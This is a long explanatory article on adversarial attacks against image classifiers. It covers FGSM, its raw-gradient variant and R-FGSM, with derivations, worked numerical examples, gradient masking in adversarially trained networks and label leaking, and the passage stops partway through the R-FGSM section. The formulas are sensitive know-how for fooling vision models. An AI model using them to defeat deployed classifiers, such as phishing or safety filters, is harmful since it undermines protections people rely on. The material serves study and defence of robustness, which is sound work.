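# FGSM, R-FGSM, BIM and Universal Adversarial Perturbations: How Four Attacks on Image Classifiers Work and Which Survive Image Changes

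## What it means to attack an image classifier with a small perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "washer". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, which are tuned by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that makes the trained classifier give a wrong label. A person looking at the changed picture, called an adversarial example, still sees the same panda, perhaps with some faint noise.

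Ordinary noise seldom makes a network misclassify an image. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise changes the image much more. So the attacker has to compute the perturbation. Four well-known methods are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the same method with a random first step (R-FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that works on most images.

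Such attacks worked on simpler classifiers earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them for deep image networks. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They had to repeat the search with different weights on keeping the change small and on producing the chosen label, and *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, calls it time-consuming and impractical.

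### Pixels, probabilities and the loss

A digital colour image is an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. Inception v3, a Google network that many papers attack, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. Each input therefore holds 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, and the attacker may change every one of them.

The network produces a score for each class. A final operation, softmax, turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as the probabilities of the classes. The label is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that is the usual test for such networks, has 1,000 classes.

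The loss measures how badly the network has done on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for an image x with true class y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

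A higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. With 1,000 classes, a loss under 0.69 guarantees the right label, because the true class has more than half of the probability. The label is certain to be wrong once the loss exceeds 6.91, because the true class has less than a thousandth of the probability and some other class must have more. Between these values, the label depends on how the network distributes the remaining probability among the other classes. This is why Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, sometimes call the output of an attack a "candidate" adversarial image.

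To increase the loss efficiently, the attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each number. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the image's 268,203 values rises. An entry of +0.02 means that raising that value by 1 adds about 0.02 to the loss. If the entry is −0.02, lowering the value by 1 has that effect. One could estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly in turn and running the network again, but that would take 268,203 extra runs per image. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. Farther away the slopes may be different, and the four attacks differ largely in how they deal with that.

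### The limit on the perturbation

With no limit, the attacker's task would be trivial: replace the panda with a photograph of a bus. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the task as an optimisation problem. Writing δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations that the rules allow, the attacker wants to

maximise J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

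They make this part of a larger problem, in which a defender picks the parameters that make the attacker's best result as low as possible. No formula is known for the exact maximum in a deep network, and Mądry and colleagues treat FGSM and its many-step version as ways to approximate it. In this formulation the attacker fixes the size of the change and does as much damage as that size permits, whereas Szegedy's group in 2013 fixed the wrong label and minimised the size of the change.

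Most work on these attacks defines S with one of two measures of size. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For a grey image of four pixels, the perturbations (8, 0, 0, 0) and (8, −8, 8, −8) both have an ℓ∞ norm of 8, but their ℓ2 norms are 8 and √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16. The gap is much larger on a full Inception input, where changing a single value by 8 still gives an ℓ2 norm of 8, but changing all 268,203 values by 8 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 4,143.

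An ℓ∞ limit restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so it makes sense for the attacker to change nearly all of them. This limit is usually called the budget and written ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, each further change leaves less room for others. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses both kinds, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 and an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, for images whose ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms average about 250 and 50,000.

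These norms only approximate what a person would notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for preferring ℓ∞: an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one step of its scale, so a reasonable classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. Real networks can respond to changes almost that small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 mislabel images by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1 in 255.

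Two pictures can look alike even when the difference between them has a large norm. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rotated handwritten digits by 20 degrees, which exceeds any reasonable pixel budget but leaves the digits perfectly legible. A network that Mądry's group had trained to withstand small perturbations still classified over 95% of the rotated digits correctly. When Tramèr's group then added a small perturbation, computed in many steps, to the rotated digits, the network's accuracy fell to 65%. A network that resists perturbations within a budget may therefore still fail on other changes that people would overlook.

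### Clipping and scales

A perturbed image must still be an image, so every value has to stay between 0 and 255. Attack programs enforce this by clipping, that is, by moving any value outside the range to its nearest end. Kurakin and colleagues combine this with the budget in a single formula, where x is the original value and x′ the proposed one:

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

Suppose ε is 16 and the attack raises a value of 250 by the full budget. An 8-bit image cannot store the result, 266, so clipping reduces it to 255 and the value changes by only 5. Very bright and very dark areas can therefore change by less than the full budget.

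Papers also use different units for ε. Many divide pixel values by 255 and state ε on the resulting scale of 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 converts it back, so 0.031 is a budget of about 8 and 0.063 is about 16. The same factor converts ℓ2 norms. Tramèr and colleagues write their budget as 16/256, which converts to 15.9, or effectively 16. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

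The best-known picture in the field shows a panda that GoogLeNet classifies as a "gibbon" after a small perturbation. Its caption gives the budget ε as 0.007, which corresponds to 1 step on the 8-bit pixel scale. Multiplying 0.007 by 255 gives 1.8, which is wrong because Goodfellow and colleagues measured ε after GoogLeNet had converted the pixels to its own internal range.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

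An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, the target t. An untargeted attacker therefore raises J(x + δ, y), the loss for the true label y, whereas a targeted attacker lowers J(x + δ, t), the loss computed as if t were the true label. Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks strictly more powerful.

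The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks matters on ImageNet because many of the 1,000 classes are similar. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which is a minor error. Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced a variant that targets the least-likely class, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image. For a good classifier, that label usually has nothing to do with the picture, so a successful attack causes a more serious error, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. The attacker doesn't need to know the true class, because the target comes from the network's output.

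Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute input gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters, but definitions differ on what else the attacker may know. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, who can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Tramèr and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture and training procedure, which NIST would call gray-box. In the papers on these four attacks, "black-box" generally means only that the attacker does not have the parameters.

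All four attacks need gradients from some model, so a black-box attacker, who has no access to the target's parameters, must compute them on a different model. This can work because a perturbation computed on one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer using a single gradient step towards the least-likely class with a budget of 16. Inception v3 mislabels 22.0% of clean ImageNet images. Its error rate rose to 69.6% with perturbations computed on Inception v3 itself, and to 43.8% with perturbations computed on Inception v4, a related network. The transferred perturbations therefore caused a little under half as many extra errors as those computed on the target.

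White-box attacks remain the standard test because they show the worst case, but criminals do not necessarily use them. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

### Error rate and fooling rate

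An attack's success can be measured by its error rate or its fooling rate. The error rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels. The fooling rate, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use for universal perturbations, is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, regardless of the true label.

In a hypothetical set of ten images, a classifier labels eight correctly, and an attack then changes five of those eight labels to wrong ones. If the two images that were already mislabeled keep their labels, seven of the ten labels are now wrong, so the error rate is 70%, and five have changed, so the fooling rate is 50%. But an attack can also correct a mistake by accident, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. If this attack corrects both mistakes, five labels are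 wrong and seven have changed, so the error rate is 50% and the fooling rate is 70%.

With no attack, the fooling rate is zero, but the error rate is the share of images the classifier already gets wrong, which is 20% in this example. An error rate of 70% in one paper and a fooling rate of 70% in another therefore do not necessarily mean that the two attacks are equally strong. Some experiments avoid this problem by counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which here gives five out of eight, or 62.5%. ImageNet papers also often report a "top-5" error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true class is not among the five most probable. The 69.6% for Inception v3 is its top-1 error, and its top-5 error is 42.7%.

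The four attacks differ in how much computation each new image requires and in what determines the result. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a variant of BIM that starts from a random point within the budget.

| Attack | Gradient computations per new image | Does the perturbation depend on the image? | Does chance enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | Yes | No |
| R-FGSM | 1 | Yes | Yes, in the signs of the first step |
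| BIM | 1 per step (20 steps at ε = 16 in the original version) | Yes | No, except in PGD |
| Universal perturbation | 0, after a long computation on a set of other images | No | Yes, in the order of those images |

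## The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 as a fast alternative to the search that Szegedy's group had used. The attacker computes the input gradient once, then raises every pixel value by the full budget ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the input gradient, and the sign function changes its positive entries to +1 and its negative entries to −1, leaving zeros unchanged.

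### Deriving the formula

Because no formula gives the perturbation δ that maximises a deep network's loss within the budget, FGSM uses the first-order approximation. This treats the loss as if it kept the same slope everywhere that it has at the original image. Writing g₁, …, gₙ for the entries of the input gradient:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel value now has a term of its own, and the limit on one change does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|, and the predicted gain in loss is

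ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

The size of a gradient entry affects the predicted gain but not the perturbation. With a gradient of (0.02, −0.01, 0.001, −0.03) and a budget of 8, the perturbation is (8, −8, 8, −8) and the predicted gain is 8 × 0.061 = 0.488. The fourth pixel accounts for 0.24 of that gain and the third for only 0.008, yet both change by 8.

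The budget defines a box around the image, and FGSM moves the image to one of the box's corners. Every corner is an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from the original image. Clipping to the range 0 to 255 pulls some values back from the corner, but the clipped image is still the best choice under the first-order approximation, because each value has moved as far in the useful direction as the budget and the range allow. If ε is a whole number, the result needs no rounding to fit an 8-bit image.

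A targeted attacker subtracts the step instead, giving x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)) for the target label t.

### The raw-gradient variant

The sign appears in the formula only because the budget limits each pixel separately. If the attacker instead limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to r, the best first-order choice is to move along the gradient itself:

δ = r · g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of r‖g‖₂

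For the same four-pixel gradient, setting r to 16, the ℓ2 norm of the FGSM perturbation, gives a raw-gradient perturbation of about (8.6, −4.3, 0.4, −12.8). Its predicted gain is 0.60, compared with 0.49 for FGSM. It changes the pixels that matter most by more than FGSM does, but its largest change, 12.8, exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8. Scaling the whole perturbation down until its largest change is 8 reduces the predicted gain to 0.37.

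The versions of FGSM with and without the sign function are easy to confuse. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used library of attacks, gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. With that formula, ε no longer limits the change to a pixel, and the size of the perturbation depends on the size of the gradient.

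### A worked example with four pixels

For example, a logistic regression model can classify a four-pixel grey image as a 3 or a 7. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant of 1 to get a score s. A positive score means "3", and the probability of "3" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

For the image (120, 80, 200, 60) and the weights in the table below, the score is 2.4 − 2.4 + 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6. The classifier therefore says "3", with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. Suppose the image really is a 3. The input gradient is then each weight multiplied by −(1 − 0.65), so its signs are the opposite of the weights' signs. With a budget of 8, FGSM gives:

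| Pixel value | Weight | Input gradient | Change | New value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.02 | −0.0071 | −8 | 112 | −0.16 |
| 80 | −0.03 | +0.0106 | +8 | 88 | −0.24 |
| 200 | +0.01 | −0.0035 | −8 | 192 | −0.08 |
| 60 | −0.04 | +0.0142 | +8 | 68 | −0.32 |

The score falls by 0.8 to −0.2, and the label flips to "7". The loss rises by 0.36, more than the 0.28 that the first-order approximation predicts, because the loss curves upwards. No other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more, because the loss depends on the image only through the score, and each pixel's change already lowers the score as much as the budget allows. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM exact for logistic regression. With three or more classes, it is usually not exact, even for a linear model, because one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every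 class at once.

A budget of 8 is larger than necessary to flip this image's label. The weights' absolute values add up to 0.10, so any budget above 0.6/0.10 = 6 works.

Random changes do much worse. If each pixel moves by +8 or −8 at random, only 2 of the 16 possible combinations flip the label. The gap widens quickly as the image grows. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, FGSM changes the score by εmn. Random changes mostly cancel, and if all the weights have size m, they typically change the score by only about εm√n. For the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, a weight size of 0.0001 and a budget of 1, FGSM changes the score by 26.8 and random signs change it by about 0.05.

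### The linear explanation

Szegedy's group had suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, and pictured these examples as rare pockets scattered finely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks behave almost linearly around real images. In an almost linear function with many inputs, tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. They reasoned that the direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than the exact point it reaches. These claims can be tested separately, and the main objections apply to different ones.

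### Are networks nearly linear around real images?

Engineers choose network components that behave linearly over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. A common component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation designed for a linear model should therefore also cause errors in a deep network, and tested this with FGSM.

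Most of their tests used MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and let each pixel change by up to 0.25 of its range, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale. One test used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
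| Shallow softmax (a linear model with ten classes) | MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% on its mistakes |

A budget of 64 is four times the usual limit for photographs. Goodfellow's group justified it by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it has no simple equivalent on the 0 to 255 scale.

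The RBF network responds strongly only to images close to stored patterns, which makes it far from linear. FGSM still caused it to make many errors, but its confidence in them was almost zero, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The networks built from linear pieces made their errors with high confidence.

High error rates alone don't prove linearity, since FGSM only needs the loss to be high at the far end of the step. Goodfellow's group tested linearity more directly by varying ε and tracking a maxout network's class scores before softmax for one image of a 4. The ten scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner later used their own attack on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured the scores along a straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target class's score rose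 mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A gentle curve can also give a correlation that high, so this result doesn't rule out the bends that make FGSM less effective.

### Do tiny changes add up?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the inference from the εmn formula that large images should be easier to attack than small ones. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score that it has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant.

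To check this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on the original 28 × 28 digits and then on digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Using the raw-gradient variant, they measured how large a perturbation had to be for the classifiers to misclassify 99% of test digits. The required ℓ2 norm was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, that is a typical change of about 42 per pixel in the small images and 40 in the large ones, so the change per pixel was almost the same even though the large images had over 50 times as many pixels.

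The objection holds for enlarged digits, where each new pixel repeats what its neighbours show. It is weaker for detailed photographs. If the contributions of many pixels to the original score largely cancel, that score grows more slowly than n, whereas the contributions of the FGSM perturbation all push the score in the same direction. How much the original contributions cancel depends on the data and the classifier, not just the number of pixels.

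Tanay and Griffin also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right-hand pixels about equally. To flip an image's label, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, a change of about 128 per pixel that anyone would see. So linearity and 10,000 pixels together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

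Tanay and Griffin call their alternative boundary tilting. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, a classifier can give it a large weight without losing accuracy, because the pixel never varies. An attacker can then change the pixel slightly and move the score a lot. Geometrically, the boundary between the classes has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, and it now passes close to the images. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers had strong adversarial examples when training put little penalty on large weights, and that a heavy penalty reduced the effect to a minimum.

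This corrects the linear explanation without replacing it. Small changes do add up in a linear classifier, as the four-pixel example shows, but whether they change the label before a person notices them depends on how the weights relate to the data. Tanay and Griffin's experiments use only linear classifiers, so they don't show how much tilting occurs in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, but only as a conjecture.

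### Does direction matter more than position?

If a network is nearly linear, any large enough perturbation that points roughly the same way as the gradient should fool it. Adversarial examples then fill wide regions instead of tiny pockets, but random noise should not produce them because it has no consistent direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on noisy digits to test whether random noise protects against FGSM. One network was trained with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with changes drawn uniformly from between those values. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of images respectively, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Noise of the same size evidently did almost nothing to prepare the network for changes in the direction FGSM uses. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although such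 training has a serious flaw that R-FGSM was designed to address.

The importance of direction would also explain transfer. Goodfellow's group proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier and so share its weak directions. They computed adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax model and an RBF network. When the softmax model and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The more linear model agreed more often, as expected under the hypothesis. But even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance, and it agreed with the softmax model about as often (53.6%). The group took this to mean that the RBF network also has a strong linear component.

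Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain the shared directions differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and small perturbations can reverse them. On this view, an adversarial perturbation adds real but fragile evidence for the wrong class.

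In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

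If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of one network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five types of network on the mislabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were the ones the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often, which fits the idea that transfer comes from shared fragile patterns. When they removed such patterns from the training images, ordinary training produced a much more robust network. This result is hard to explain if the linear design of networks is the only cause of adversarial examples.

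These results concern stronger attacks than FGSM, and Ilyas's group say there may be other causes too. They mention that another researcher built adversarial examples that do not rely on predictive patterns. A later reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions whether the fragile patterns are truly useful. The two accounts could both be partly right. Near-linearity would explain why one gradient is enough to find a damaging direction, and predictive patterns in the data would explain why different networks share it.

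### Strengths

FGSM's main advantage is speed, because it computes only one gradient per image. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that FGSM ran in 0.51 seconds on a vision transformer, while ten steps of PGD took 4.04 seconds. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another.

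FGSM also transfers well for such a simple method. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a standard network, with a budget of 16, and tested them on seven other networks. FGSM caused errors on 54.6% of images for VGG-16 and 32.8% for Inception v3, and it beat BIM on all seven networks. It was much less successful on vision transformers, with 11.9% for the standard design. Attacks built specifically for transfer now do far better on all of these networks.

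### Weaknesses

FGSM relies on the first-order approximation for a step as large as the budget allows, and the approximation may not hold that far from the original image. Suppose that, along the chosen direction, a step of size t raises the loss by 0.2t − 0.01t². The gain peaks at 1.0 when t is 10 and falls back to zero when t is 20. At a budget of 16, the approximation predicts a gain of 3.2, but the actual gain is 0.64.

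Real networks show signs of the same overshooting. When Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, untargeted FGSM fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 images, with an average ε of about 1. When Wang and colleagues fixed ε at 16, FGSM caused errors on only 49.2% of images for ResNet-50, even though they had computed the perturbations on that same network. The comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ, but it fits a loss that rises at first and then bends.

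Reaching a particular wrong label is harder still. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, FGSM reached a randomly chosen target for only 2% of images, even with a free choice of ε, and never reached the least-likely class. Their own attack reached both kinds of target every time, with average changes of 1.5 and 2.6 per pixel value respectively. A single step towards the least-likely class can still cause many errors, as Tramèr's group found, but the wrong label is nearly always a class other than the target.

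FGSM also changes images more than necessary, because it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. In the 2025 Frank-Wolfe experiments, it altered all 150,528 values of each input, including those with almost no influence on the loss. With ε set to 8, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was about 3,100. An attacker can reduce ε by trial and error, but every affected pixel still changes by the same amount.

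FGSM also fails if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the image doesn't change. Carlini and Wagner saw this with defensive distillation, a training procedure that made a network's scores roughly 100 times larger. The probability of the chosen class then rounded to exactly 1, and the gradient became zero. Adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner's own attack found one for every image.

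### FGSM on current networks

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, tested a range of attacks on DeiT, a family of vision transformers, using 100 ImageNet classes. With a budget of 8, FGSM cut the small model's accuracy from 80.9% to 40.7% and the larger base model's from 81.5% to 45.4%. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 26, more than three times the FGSM budget, lowered the small model's accuracy only to 74.8%. So the direction of the change still matters a great deal in networks designed years after the 2014 experiments. But FGSM left about half of the correct answers intact, far more than BIM did.

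FGSM on its own is therefore a poor test of safety, because it can make a vulnerable network look fairly robust. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes attacks on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a budget of about 26. On images that the network had labelled correctly, accuracy was still 91.16% under FGSM but fell to 8.4% under PGD with the same budget.

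Researchers now use FGSM mostly as a low-compute baseline alongside stronger attacks, as Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) do in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) applies it to networks that classify brain scans, both directly and by transfer. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) compares a new measure of robustness with FGSM and other methods, and adapts FGSM to models that answer questions about images. In that version, the attacker raises the loss on a reference answer and checks whether the model's new answer still matches it. Other methods also use the gradient-sign step. R-FGSM puts a random step before it, and BIM repeats it many times.

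## FGSM with a random first step (R-FGSM)

R-FGSM moves every pixel value up or down at random, then takes a gradient-sign step. Tramèr and colleagues, who call it R+FGSM, introduced the attack in 2017 because some networks resisted FGSM without being robust.

Those networks came from adversarial training, a defence in which the training program attacks some of the images and trains the network to give them their correct labels. The network keeps changing, so the program has to compute new perturbations at every training step, and a fast attack is therefore useful. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 this way on ImageNet, using a single gradient-sign step towards the least-likely class. With a budget of 16, that attack cut an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy to 29.5%, but the adversarially trained network scored 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images. But many small steps towards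 the least-likely class reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Ideally, adversarial training would lower the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Single-step training lowers the loss only at the one point that FGSM picks. Tramèr's group showed that two very different kinds of network can achieve this. In a robust network, the loss is low everywhere within the budget:

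J(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max J(x + δ, y) ≈ 0

But the training loss is also low if a damaging perturbation exists and FGSM misses it:

J(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max J(x + δ, y)

Tramèr's group call this outcome a degenerate minimum. Training can reach it because the network's parameters also determine the input gradient, which FGSM uses to pick its point. The group compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

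The loss only has to bend close to the image for this to happen. Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel value by up to 16, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| Change to the pixel | −16 | −8 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +8 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 2.82 |

At the original image the slope is −0.04, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 16. The first-order approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.64, but the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Raising the pixel instead increases the loss to 2.82.

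This effect is called gradient masking. The local gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high, so gradient attacks look weaker than they should. Wiyatno and colleagues use the term for any defence that hides useful gradients, including those that make the gradient vanish. In the example above, the gradient points the wrong way but has not vanished.

Tramèr's group found several signs of masking in Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3. They compared it with a standard Inception v3 on 1,000 test images. On the standard model, a single step reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, but on the adversarially trained model it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.13 on the standard model to 0.02 on the adversarially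 trained one. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

Transferred perturbations gave stronger evidence. Single-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself caused a top-1 error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on Inception v4 caused 36.3%. A single-step attacker therefore did better without access to the network than with it. Kurakin's group had expected the network to resist black-box attacks, because the many-step attacks that defeated it transferred poorly.

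Perturbations made with the trained network also worked poorly on other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of images with these perturbations, compared with 39.2% with perturbations made using the standard Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to resist a particular kind of perturbation, its own perturbations should still have worked well on networks without that training.

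In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) watched masking develop as they trained a network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts after 4,000 training steps, but PGD raised it far more after 60,000. The average loss under FGSM also stopped rising steadily with the budget, but it kept rising in a network trained on PGD examples. Plotting the loss against the budget is therefore a simple way to look for masking.

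### Label leaking

Kurakin's group found another problem when they trained Inception v3 on ordinary FGSM examples, which depend on the true label. The attack made images easier for the resulting model to classify. The model correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 87.0% of images that FGSM had attacked with a budget of 16.

This is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In the earlier four-pixel example, FGSM changes an image of a 3 by (−8, +8, −8, +8) and an image of a 7 by (+8, −8, +8, −8). A more complex network could learn to recognise these two patterns and identify the digit correctly whatever the rest of the image shows.

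They define a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not use it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow's group had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at a budget of about 77. Nobody had noticed the leaked labels because errors caused by the attack mostly outweighed them.

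The effect disappeared when Kurakin's group used the least-likely class for both training and testing. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, whose perturbations are probably harder to predict. The group therefore advises against testing robustness with any single-step attack that uses the true label. Tramèr's group used the least-likely class in their main ImageNet tests, and on MNIST they trained with the network's own predicted label.

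### The algorithm

R-FGSM splits the budget ε between a random step of size α and a gradient-sign step of size ε − α:

x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

Here z is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, so each pixel value is equally likely to move up or down. The attacker computes the gradient once, at the new point x′. The two steps add up to at most ε, so the attacker only needs to clip the result to the range 0 to 255. The least-likely-class version subtracts the gradient-sign step, as targeted FGSM does.

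Tramèr's group set α to half the budget ε. With ε = 16 and α = 8, each value moves up or down by 8 in the random step and again in the gradient step. If the random sign and the gradient sign are independent, then before clipping about half the values return to where they started, a quarter rise by 16 and a quarter fall by 16. For an image with n values, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is then ε√(n/2), about 71% of FGSM's.

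The first-order gain is only half that of FGSM. On average the random step contributes nothing, because it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. If the gradient is about the same at x and x′, the gradient-sign step contributes

(ε − α)‖g‖₁ = ½ε‖g‖₁

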